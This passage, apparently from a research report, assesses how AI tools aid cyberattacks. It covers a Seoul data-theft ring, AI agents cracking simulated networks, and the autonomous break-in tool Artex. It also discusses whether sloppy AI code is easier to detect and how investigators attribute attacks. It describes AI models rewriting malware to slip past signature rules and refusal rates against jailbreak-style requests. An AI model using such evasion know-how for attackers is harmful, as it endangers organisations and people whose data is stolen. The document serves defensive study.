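The ringleader's background doesn't explain the increase either. He had no formal training in computing and told investigators that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs, but he had also worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks. He had that experience both before and after he adopted AI, so it can't account for the difference between the two periods. The Seoul police concluded that AI is lowering the barrier to entry for cybercrime, but this case is poor evidence for that because he wasn't a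 novice when he started using AI.

Two other changes are more of a problem because they happened at the same time as the switch to AI. One is the choice of targets. 박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, for ZDNet Korea, that the attacks became indiscriminate once the ringleader was using AI seriously. An attacker who chooses targets indiscriminately will probably break into more organisations without becoming more skilled, because more of them will be weakly defended. However, the ringleader may have been able to attack indiscriminately only because AI did the work. In that case, the change of targets is part of the uplift.

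He also changed his other tools. In the first year he ran a program that searches websites for weaknesses. Afterwards he combined an AI coding agent with Artex, an open-source Chinese system that carries out simulated break-ins by itself. The 16-fold increase reflects all of these changes together. Some of it might have come from automation that didn't need a language model, and one person's record isn't enough to separate that effect from the language model's.

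Extra people are unlikely to explain the rise in break-ins. The police arrested five accomplices between July and September, so the ring was shrinking around the time its break-ins multiplied, although the accomplices may not have done any of the hacking. The ringleader may also have worked faster because he knew the police were getting closer. That might have doubled his output, but it is unlikely to have multiplied it by 16.

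So AI, or tools built around it, probably let an experienced attacker operate on a much larger scale. We can't tell whether it also made each attempt more likely to succeed without a count of the failures.

The ring made little money from its added capability. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, but 박 reports that only one paid, handing over 300,000 won (about $230). The obstacle to profit was evidently persuading victims to pay rather than breaking in, and AI doesn't seem to have helped much with that.

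But an attacker's income is a poor measure of harm. A golf club's refusal to pay doesn't help the people whose data the ring stole, and some of the records from private academies contained sensitive information about children. The number of break-ins is also a poor measure, because some expose far more records than others. Three insurance sellers lost 3.22 million records, about 39% of the total, while 21 golf courses lost 1.2 million. On average, each insurance seller lost almost 19 times as many records as each golf course. If the indiscriminate attacks mostly hit small organisations, the harm rose by much less than 16 times.

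The Seoul police also said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation. That is plausible, and the tools aren't unique to one man. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials suspect attackers used Artex against several banks that autumn. Microsoft has linked Artex to attacks on hundreds of organisations by a China-linked group. Still, a single case that the police chose to announce can't show what a typical attacker gains, because someone who used the same tools and failed would not have made the news.

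### AI agents on simulated networks

The ringleader in Seoul was an experienced person directing his tools. The AI Security Institute has tested how far models get without human help on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack estimated to take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, but the network was small and weakly defended.

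Eight months later, two OpenAI models beat a much harder range. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The builders had also reviewed its design for security, according to AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models therefore had to find a way in that nobody had intended, whereas earlier tests, including RAND's, resembled puzzles made to be solvable.

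GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

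Twelve successes in twelve runs would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all the runs were on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

The test also left out several things that real attackers face:

- The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
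- A setup error gave the models a head start.

The lack of a security team probably matters most for the dispute about AI's mistakes. An agent can be noisy and clumsy on an undefended range and lose only time when an attempt fails, whereas on a defended network the same attempt might end the attack. The institute's result therefore can't show whether the faults Larson describes would have stopped these models.

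It is uncertain how much the safeguards would help. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, and a refusal rate for single requests doesn't directly give the chance of stopping an attack, because an attack takes many requests. The model might refuse any of them, but attackers can also try again, as RAND's participants did.

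Results on real products are less lopsided. The testing company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for an AI model. The improvement between the models is large at every level except the top one, where neither solved any challenges. GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy every time the equipment worked, but it failed most of Irregular's hard challenges.

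Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the institute's ranges, responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice makes sense even though the test measured what the models can do and not uplift, which would require a comparison with people attacking the same network without AI.

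Almost none of RAND's participants could complete much easier attacks, so a novice who had this agent without its safeguards would owe nearly all of any success to it. A state agency with its own experts might have broken into Zero Energy without the agent. It would gain mainly if the agent was cheaper or faster, or let it attack many networks at once.

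## Whether careless AI code is easier to detect and stop

Security products detect malware in two main ways. Signature detection compares a program with known malicious files or code patterns. It is fast, uses little computing power and can block a file before it runs, but it only works if somebody has already seen that file or something like it. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, such as opening sensitive files and then contacting an unfamiliar server. It can catch new malware, but it uses more computing power, and harmless programs do many of the same things.

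AI should weaken signature detection more than behavioral detection. An attacker can ask a model for a new program for each victim, and a one-off like the script in the Huntress case matches no known file. But a program that steals files still has to open them and send them somewhere, and behavioral detection can look for those actions.

Arctic Wolf Labs reports that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of its 22,331 files at the time it collected them. This figure may overstate how much malware the products missed, because some of the files may be harmless scripts that Arctic Wolf's rules matched by mistake. There is also no comparable figure for new malware written by people, which signatures often miss at first too.

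### Experiments with AI-written variants

Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork compared the two kinds of detection directly in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026). They had Cursor, an AI coding tool, write a short script that compressed a dummy folder and sent it to a server on the same computer. Cursor then wrote signature rules to catch the script, a new version of the script to get past those rules, and new rules to catch that version, continuing until there were seven scripts.

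Each new version got past the existing rules until an update written for that version caught it. But when the researchers ran the scripts, all seven read the folder, made an archive and opened a network connection. The researchers wrote two behavioural rules for Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, and these detected all seven.

This supports the basic idea, but the comparison favoured the behavioural rules. Cursor had instructions to get past the signature rules and could test each new script against them, but nobody asked it to get past the behavioural rules. The signature rules were also narrow, and the researchers think a person would probably have written more general ones. The behavioural rules also had the advantage of naming the exact folder and connection the researchers had chosen, whereas a real defender doesn't know in advance which folder an attacker will want.

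The study gives no error rates. The researchers didn't run any harmless programs, so they couldn't measure false alarms, and an ordinary backup program that read the folder might well have set off the first rule. They had no misses in seven scripts, but even with a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 35%. All seven were versions of one script with one aim, so they weren't a random sample.

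Roedig and colleagues also acknowledge that Falco judges each event separately, so they had to read the logs themselves to link the file access to the network connection. This was easy because the two events happened almost at the same time, but it would be harder on a busy network.

Signatures did better in a second experiment. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write many versions of a program that simulated data theft, for $0.41 to $0.73 per working version. The versions looked different enough to confuse some software that groups similar malware. But the code joining the program's parts stayed the same, and a single signature for that code caught every version. This may be partly because the researchers had divided the program into parts themselves. The study didn't test behavioural detection.

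The two results are compatible. In Cork, Cursor could check each new script against the rules it had to evade, while Hortea and colleagues could study the finished programs before choosing a signature. In both experiments, the side that could adapt to the other's finished work won. An attacker who uses a new program for each victim will usually have that advantage, since defenders don't have a copy until the attack begins.

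If signatures fail, defenders need to know whether behavioural rules written for older malware will still work. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* offers some evidence, because its researchers also compared the suspicious events that the AI-written scripts and the original malware triggered when they ran. They measured the overlap like this:

overlap = events that both scripts trigger / events that either script triggers

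The median overlap in the study was 84.5%, and 48.4% of the AI-written scripts triggered exactly the same events as the originals. For comparison, if two scripts each triggered ten events and had nine in common, their overlap would be 9/11, or 82%. The result is encouraging for defenders, but the models had worked from step-by-step descriptions of the real malware, which made similar behaviour likely. An attacker who asks for something new may get a program that behaves less like the malware defenders know.

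### Do signs of AI help to catch it?

Careless AI-written code could also be easier to catch because it looks like AI wrote it. This argument has four premises:

1. AI-written code carries recognisable signs of AI.
2. Defenders can see those signs in time.
3. The signs separate malicious code from harmless code.
4. Attackers will keep leaving them.

Some AI-written malware shows signs that AI wrote it, but nobody knows what share does. Arctic Wolf's collection can't be used to estimate the share, because its analysts chose the files by looking for those signs. VoidLink's AI-written code passed for the work of human experts.

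The second premise is weaker. Compiling a program removes the telltale comments, though Lindsay Kaye told Zorz that uniform log messages may survive. Other signs, such as VoidLink's planning documents, never reach the victim. In many published cases, analysts found the signs only after the attack, when they could help explain it but not prevent it.

Signs in network traffic are more useful because defenders can look for them during an attack. One example comes from Artex, the automated break-in tool that the alleged ringleader in Seoul used. The FBI, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports that the word "artex" may appear in file names and in the label that a program gives itself when it contacts a website. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI.)

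The third premise is false for most signs, because ordinary developers use AI too. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), a study of how to identify which model wrote a piece of code, cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30% of the company's code. The share is probably higher now.

A rule that flags code with signs of AI would raise many false alarms even if only a small share of harmless code had those signs, because harmless code is so much more common than malware. For example, a company might see 100,000 new scripts a month, of which 10 are malicious. If half of the malicious scripts and 30% of the harmless ones had signs of AI, the rule would flag about 30,000 scripts, only five of them malicious. If just 1% of the harmless scripts had the signs, the rule would still raise about 200 false alarms for every real one.

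Signs of AI help defenders more when they already have another reason to be suspicious. Kaye's team investigates advertising fraud, where criminals used to release tens of fake apps per campaign and now use AI to release hundreds. The apps look mass-produced or share technical features, which should help investigators who have identified one fraudulent app find the rest, though there are also many more to find.

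The fourth premise is doubtful. The FBI warns that attackers may change or fake the labels their tools send. Attackers would have more reason to remove a sign of AI if security products used it to block programs. The Cork experiment suggests that a model can rewrite a script to get past a known rule with very little human effort. So signs of AI are probably most reliable while few products depend on them.

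Defects in malware can help defenders more directly than signs that AI wrote it. For example, bugs prevent deepseek_rootkit, a worm in Arctic Wolf's collection, from hiding as a rootkit should, which presumably makes it easier to find. It can still spread by itself and mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Some other samples in the collection tried to load a component that didn't exist and stopped before doing anything malicious, so nobody needed to detect them to prevent harm.

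### Noise against speed

The best argument that sloppiness helps defenders comes from AI agents that carry out attacks, because they tend to be noisy. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes one such system, Artex. A person gives it a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security tools and record what they find. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks.

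The FBI said in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that Artex produces a lot of noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, but that its speed gives defenders little time for a coordinated response. Some attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. *Vulnerability Discovered in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a page of bulletins from the incident-response company Arete, makes the same point in almost the same words, but it lists the FBI's notice as a source, so it isn't independent confirmation.

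Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) comes from a team that investigated such intrusions. According to the summary of its figures in Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, one attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case it took 15 minutes. In another intrusion, an agent created 240 log entries while trying to gain control of a server. A third agent was far from stealthy, using a company's own notification system to email more than 1,300 of its users.

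Noise and speed affect different parts of the same race. Defenders can stop an attack if:

time to notice + time to respond < time the attacker needs

Defenders notice a noisy attack sooner, but they can still fail to stop it if it is also fast. For example, suppose a human attacker needs three days, and the defenders notice after one day and take four hours to respond. They stop the attack with 44 hours to spare. If an AI agent needs only three hours and is so noisy that the defenders notice within five minutes, the same four-hour response ends more than an hour too late, even though they noticed the attack almost 300 times faster.

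The published times can be tied to AI because investigators linked those intrusions to Artex. But they measure how quickly attackers worked, and comparable figures for how quickly defenders responded to Artex don't seem to be public. The FBI's figure also covers only "some" intrusions, so a typical one may well take longer. How much time AI saved is unclear too. Cisco Talos says Artex speeds up work that may have taken skilled teams hours or days, but this is a broad estimate, and a skilled person can break into a badly protected network in an afternoon without AI.

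Noise also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices an attack, or as Tracebit puts it, "loud is different from caught". The 240 log entries would have been mixed in with records of other network activity, and somebody had to work out which ones mattered while the agent kept going. Failed attempts also take the attacker little effort. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that these tools succeed through persistence and the number of attempts they make, without needing new exploits. An agent can therefore fail 200 times and still get in.

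Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested whether decoys could turn the noise into a useful alert. It ran a modified version of Artex with six AI models in a copy of a company's cloud system. It planted decoys that no legitimate user would have reason to touch, along with nine traps meant to mislead the agents. One trap was a fake security report that described real, vulnerable systems as decoys.

The agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs. For five of the six models, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. The traps also seem to have worked without anyone responding to the alerts. The agents reached a goal in 58 of 60 runs (97%) without decoys or traps, but in only 11 of 59 (19%) with them.

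This is some of the best evidence that the faults of AI agents can help defenders. The agents searched so widely that they revealed themselves, and they apparently accepted false information they could have checked. The result may be weaker on a real network, and attackers may adapt once such traps are common. Tracebit also has an obvious interest in the outcome.

Even with traps, defenders sometimes had little time to respond. GPT-5.6 Cyber reached a goal in only one of ten runs, but it did so in about 12 minutes. GLM-5.3 succeeded in five of nine runs. It first touched a trap after a median of about three minutes and succeeded after a median of 48. An alert team could do a lot in the roughly 45 minutes between, but a company whose security staff are asleep probably couldn't.

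AI-run attacks may also become quieter. In Tracebit's test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of more than 12 minutes to touch a decoy, much longer than the other models, though it never reached a goal. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* argues that agents could attack slowly and steal data a little at a time, making the attack "nearly undetectable". This is mostly a prediction by a company that sells defences. But *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives also warn that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

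Attackers can blend in without using malware. The FBI says some take over the accounts that programs use to communicate with one another, which makes their activity look like normal business. Signature detection may then have no malicious file to match, and behavioural detection has to distinguish the attacker from the account's rightful user.

### What defenders can do

Most of the official advice is about responding faster. The FBI recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and have staff review the decision afterwards. In the example above, cutting the response time from four hours to ten minutes would stop the agent with more than two and a half hours to spare.

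An automatic response to a false alarm could cut off an employee or shut down an important service, so it needs alerts that are rarely wrong. Access to a decoy is a good trigger because legitimate users should almost never touch one. Signs of AI in a script would be a bad trigger because the system might isolate the company's own developers who use AI.

Responders also have to remove the attacker completely. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which the attacker used AI agents to set up several overlapping ways to stay in the victim's systems. If defenders had closed one, the attacker could have come back through another, so Unit 42 advises closing them all at the same time. This is hard to improvise, which is a good reason to follow Cisco Talos's advice to have a response plan and test it.

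Other advice aims to give attackers fewer ways in. The FBI tells organisations to make fewer systems publicly reachable from the internet and to replace programs' permanent passwords with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks. It also began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against fast AI-driven intrusions, according to Otto (2026) in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*.

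None of this requires defenders to know whether AI wrote the attacker's code. Existing products can also work, as Unit 42 claims they did against every AI-related sample that tried to reach one. In its notice on Artex, the FBI says security software on a network's machines blocked an attempt to spread to the network's most important servers. But such software protects only the machines it runs on, and many of the weaknesses in the FBI's list are in websites and cloud accounts.

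Noisy attacks and broken programs can still do serious harm to victims. The FBI links Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and to a breach of a backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Any alerts those attacks set off didn't prevent the harm. A program that fails can also be expensive, because the victim doesn't know at first what it did and has to pay someone to find out. When ransomware fails to save its key, a defender who detects it after it has run can't recover the files.

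## Whether mistakes with AI help identify the attacker

A mistake found too late to stop an attack may still help investigators identify the attacker. When they suspect that AI wrote a program, they can ask whether it did, which model wrote it, and who asked for it. Only the last question is about attribution, which means working out which person, group or state is behind an attack.

Knowing that AI helped write malware may not help identify the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relays Check Point's finding that the hacking group Konni was attacking software developers with a backdoor that AI had apparently helped to write. The signs of AI couldn't have pointed to Konni, because any group can use an AI model. VoidLink's exposed files showed which AI programming tool its developer had used, but Check Point's reports don't name the developer.

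### How stylometry works

Stylometry is the practice of inferring who wrote a text or program from measurable habits of style. For code, it usually works like this:

1. Researchers collect programs whose authors they know.
2. They turn each program into a list of numbers, such as the average length of its variable names, the share of lines that are comments, and how often the author indents with tabs instead of spaces.
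3. A learning algorithm looks for combinations of numbers that distinguish one author from another.
4. The researchers test the algorithm on programs it hasn't seen and count how often it picks the right author.

Programmers have styles recognisable enough to identify them from their code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the best early results. A 2006 study picked the right author from 30 candidates 97% of the time. A 2015 study managed 92% with 1,600 candidates, where a random guess would be right about 0.06% of the time, and a 2021 study reached 92.3% with 8,903.

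Malware is much harder to attribute than the code in these studies. The two larger studies used programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which many people solved the same problems under their own accounts. Investigators seldom have several programs that they know one criminal wrote, and the real author may not be among their candidates. An algorithm that has to choose from the list will then pick the wrong person.

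Stylometry is also less accurate on compiled programs, although some traces of the programmer's style remain. When researchers edited programs to mislead two of the leading classifiers, they succeeded in 99% of attempts. So even before attackers used AI, stylometry was better for finding leads than for proving who wrote a program.

AI may help when investigators have only a few samples of an attacker's code. In one test that Bisztray and colleagues cite, GPT-4 was given only one program by each of more than 500 programmers and identified the right author 65% to 69% of the time. Such matches would be useful leads, though about a third would be wrong.

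### Recognising the model

The same method can identify which AI model wrote a program. Bisztray and colleagues had eight models write 32,000 C programs and trained a classifier on most of them. It picked the right model from five candidates 95.4% of the time and told GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* reports nearly 90% accuracy with 20 models.

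It helps that researchers can ask a model for as many samples as they like, whereas a criminal may leave only one or two. But Bisztray and colleagues tested whole programs that models had written for set tasks, and real malware may mix the work of several models and a person. They cite a detector of AI-written code whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, after a different model reworded the code. Their test also covered only models from 2025 or earlier, and a classifier can't identify a model that wasn't in its training data.

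Even correctly identifying the AI model used to write a program narrows the search for the attacker only a little. If a million people could have written the program and they used 20 models equally, knowing the model would still leave 50,000 suspects. Investigators would find it more useful for working out which company might have a record of the request.

### Does a shared AI style hide the person?

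*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* lists attributing malware to attackers as a separate task for future research. This may be harder than identifying the model, because AI can replace the habits that stylometry relies on. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written code, gives examples of these habits, such as how programmers name things, indent lines and arrange a program's steps. It adds that stylometric methods often assume a human author and become less reliable when software standardises the style. A model that writes a whole program makes most of those choices itself, so two attackers who ask for the same thing will probably get code that reflects the model's habits more than their own.

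The best measurements of this effect are for ordinary prose. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested how well a classifier based on surface features of style could identify authors before and after AI heavily rewrote their texts. The last column subtracts the reported drop from the original accuracy:

| Texts | Accuracy before | Drop (points) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 81.0% | 38.5 | 42.5% |
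| Enron emails | 93.8% | 28.7 | 65.1% |
| Reuters news | 91.0% | 10.0 | 81.0% |

Heavy rewriting hid many authors, but far from all, and correcting only the grammar had a much smaller effect. Whoever vibe-codes malware is probably even harder to identify, because they give the model only a request, while the model in this study started from something a person had written.

An experienced developer who uses AI for a few functions still writes most of the program. Bisztray and colleagues cite a study that detected AI-written fragments with more than 96% accuracy in Java projects that mixed human and AI code. Investigators could perhaps set such fragments aside and analyse the rest.

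The attacker's own style may also show in the requests they typed to the AI, which are in ordinary prose. But investigators can study those requests only if they can obtain them.

### Imitating another group

AI can also make an attack look like someone else's. Flores, Huq and colleagues, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, describe an experiment at the security company Trend Micro. They gave an AI coding tool the company's published analysis of malware from Earth Alux, an espionage group, and tried to recreate the group's tools. The copies resembled the originals in the features the analysis had described, but they were unfinished, and turning them into working malware would have taken some expertise.

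Attackers were planting false clues long before AI-written malware. Flores and colleagues mention North Korean groups that put Russian-language traces in their programs. AI lets people who couldn't have written the code themselves imitate another group more thoroughly, using the detailed reports that security companies publish as instructions.

The experiment didn't test whether the copies would fool anyone. Flores and colleagues think the copies would mislead analysts who rely only on a group's known techniques and technical traces, but not those who also consider its servers, victims and aims. A copy based on a public report should lack whatever the report left out, so a company that still has the original malware can check for details it never published. Trend Micro publishes such reports, so it has an interest in concluding that they do more good than harm, but its advice on attribution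 still seems sound.

Attackers can also look alike without trying to, because they use the same tools. Artex, the automated break-in tool, is an extreme example. By 8 October 2026, observers had seen it running on hundreds of servers worldwide, according to 김 and 최 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*. Two weeks later, 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*, reported at least 50 copies and variants, including one in Korean. The use of a Chinese-made tool is therefore weak evidence that an attacker is Chinese. The alleged ringleader whom police caught in Seoul also used Artex.

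Knowing which model an attacker combined with Artex doesn't help much either. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a spying operation that used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The attacker who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn also used Artex with DeepSeek, but CrowdStrike treats the two as separate cases.

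### The records that AI tools keep

AI may make attackers' code less distinctive, but it also gives them more to hide, such as their AI tools' session logs. Some attackers have left these logs on servers that anyone could browse.

Attackers have long left folders open by mistake. *‘Cobalt Strike Cat’ Hits South Korean Govt Organizations and Businesses* (Apostol, 2025) describes a folder that was briefly accessible in March 2025. It contained common tools for finding website weaknesses and a list of more than 1,000 South Korean domains. This revealed the attacker's tools and intended targets, but much less about how the attacker worked.

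Two folders from the summer of 2026 revealed much more. Hunt.io, which tracks attackers' servers, found one in June and described it in July in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026). The folder held 2,431 files, including attack notes in simplified Chinese, hundreds of files of AI output and standing instructions for Claude Code. Session records from 8 to 12 June showed that attacks on targets in different countries had come from the same servers. The inconsistent file names suggested that several people were working independently.

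But Hunt.io didn't name a group. It concluded only that the language, the servers in Hong Kong and the choice of targets were consistent with attackers based in China. Investigators could have drawn much the same conclusion without the AI records.

The other folder was an operator's entire home folder, which بانوار described in August for the security company CloudSEK. The operator had exposed well over 100,000 files, including transcripts of his AI agents' sessions, the instructions he had typed to them, and a history of the commands he had run. CloudSEK used these and the files' dates to reconstruct what he did between 10 and 28 July. He directed several agents through the messaging app Telegram, and his files recorded more than 12,000 backdoors in websites.

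CloudSEK describes him as a Chinese speaker who was after money, but doesn't name him. So a session log can be excellent evidence of what an attacker did but reveal little about who the attacker is. Similarly, the North Korean file dump of 2025, which contained no AI logs, exposed an operator's working life in detail, but analysts still disagreed about his nationality.

### The South Korean bank breaches

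The most promising clue to an attacker's identity in an AI tool's records comes from the breaches of at least seven South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October, while police were still investigating.

*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company linked the attacks to a single internet address, where it found Artex and an open folder with instructions for Claude Code. The instructions contained the address of a second server, where more open folders held session histories, Artex settings and the notes that Claude Code keeps for later sessions.

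In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's CV describing results from the hacking and included personal details in the request, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but warned that it couldn't definitively identify anyone.

Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, also reports that the user first entered a birth date that would make them 19 but later gave an age of 26. Nobody has publicly verified either age or the other details.

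To trace the stolen data to a named person, investigators have to establish several links. The link between the attacks and the servers is strong. The targets in the records overlapped with the known victims closely enough for a high-confidence match, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises a BleepingComputer report.

Whoever asked for the CV probably took part in the hacking, since they had access to the tools and wanted credit for the results. But the attacker may have had partners, and police were still considering whether an organised group was responsible.

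The link between the CV and a real person is much weaker. People sometimes exaggerate in CVs to impress employers, and the user might have been writing one for somebody else or inventing a person. The change of age could be a corrected typing error, a lie to seem more experienced, or a sign that none of the CV was true.

CrowdStrike found the Telegram username from the request in other hacking-related activity. This suggests that the same person, or people sharing an account, were behind several operations. The match doesn't confirm the age or education in the CV, because someone can use an invented identity consistently for years.

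The session records don't even make the attacker's motive clear. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker wanted money, and Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find groups that might buy the stolen data. Yet Bot Mutiny's summary says the records showed no specific plan to make money. Both accounts could be true if the attacker broke in first and thought about selling the data afterwards.

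More traditional evidence did not identify the attacker any faster. Smalley reports that the authorities had linked the internet addresses in the attacks to at least 12 countries. Police told Lee's newspaper that most of the 28 addresses they had identified were used to hide the attacker's real traces. On 9 October they expanded the investigation team from 28 people to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation (서, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*). As of early December, police don't appear to have announced an arrest or confirmed the details in the CV.

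By then newspapers had published those details. If the details describe a real person who had nothing to do with the attacks, the mistake in the session log could harm that person instead of the attacker.

### What AI companies can see

If an AI company has its own copy of an attacker's requests, the attacker can't easily alter it. The company may also know how the user paid and which internet addresses they connected from. These records could do more to identify someone than anything in the malware.

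An AI company can find misuse even when there is no malware to examine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), for example, covers North Koreans who used AI to get remote jobs fraudulently.

The company can also read what the attackers typed, though this may not be much. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators mostly gave short replies such as "yes" and "continue", according to Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'* quotes him as saying that people were hardly involved once an attack began. Stylometry is of little use on a few one-word answers. As agents need less direction, their users will probably leave less of their own writing behind.

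A tool's name can also mislead investigators about which company has the records. Claude Code can work with models from companies other than Anthropic. The group that Hunt.io discovered used it with DeepSeek, and the bank attacker used it in some sessions with Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anthropic may never have received the requests in those sessions, even though the files on the server carried Claude's name.

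The bank attacker also probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, according to the CrowdStrike findings that Bot Mutiny quotes. If so, DeepSeek might see only the reseller's account, and investigators would need the reseller to identify the customer who sent the requests. Several companies in different countries might each hold part of the record.

When attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of their requests. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used or experimented with such models. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the group was using its local systems against cryptocurrency and financial firms. State groups can presumably afford the hardware and have good reason to keep their requests away from American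 companies, so AI companies' records may leave out some of the most capable attackers.

The software that runs a private model may still keep logs on the attacker's computer. To get them, investigators have to seize that computer or wait for its owner to expose it.

### What has identified people so far

In the cases published so far, police investigations have identified suspects more often than stylometry or exposed AI logs have. Seoul police analysed hacking records to find the alleged ringleader of the data-theft ring and caught six other people. Japanese police also identified a suspect in the Bandai Namco case, the teenager who allegedly used ChatGPT. Neither of the exposed folders from the summer led to anyone being publicly named, and the exposed folder from the bank breaches led only to an unverified name.

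These are only a handful of cases, and the comparison may understate how useful AI records are. An AI company could give police a customer's name without publishing it, and a session log could help convict someone police had found by other means. The public may never learn how much such records contributed.

Session logs will also become less trustworthy if attackers start planting them. An attacker can edit any log on their own server, and could use AI to write pages of plausible false conversation. Investigators may be less suspicious of a log that looks like an embarrassing mistake.

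One way to judge a record is to compare how likely it would be in each case:

strength of evidence = chance of finding the record if the suspect is guilty / chance of finding it if the suspect is innocent

Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance that a particular person is the attacker (the numbers here are invented). If they then find a CV with that person's details, and such a find is twice as likely if the person is guilty as if they are innocent, the chance rises only to about 2%. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if the person is guilty, such as the stolen files and the original session log on their own computer, would raise it from 1% to about 91%.

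Some parts of a log are much harder to fake than others. The bank attacker's records matched real victims, which would have been hard to arrange without taking part in the attacks or having access to the data. But anyone can type a false name or age in seconds, even in an otherwise genuine log. Confirming the victim records therefore does little to confirm the attacker's stated name or age.

Investigators need a record that the attacker didn't control. In the bank case, the company that ran the model for the CV session might have one, and so might the reseller if the attacker used it for that session. If the account's payments and connections led to the person in the CV, the request would be much stronger evidence, but if they led to someone else, the CV might be a false trail.

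## How much weight misuse forecasts should give these cases

A forecast of AI misuse can predict the number of attackers, attacks or successful attacks, or how much victims lose. People often call all of these "the threat", but one can rise while another falls. A report that an AI-written program was full of mistakes is good evidence about some of these measures but nearly useless for predicting others.

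### Which predictions a bad program affects

Code quality mainly affects an attack's chance of success, and only at some steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat an attack as a chain in which every step has to work:

chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 if step 1 worked × chance of step 3 if step 2 worked...

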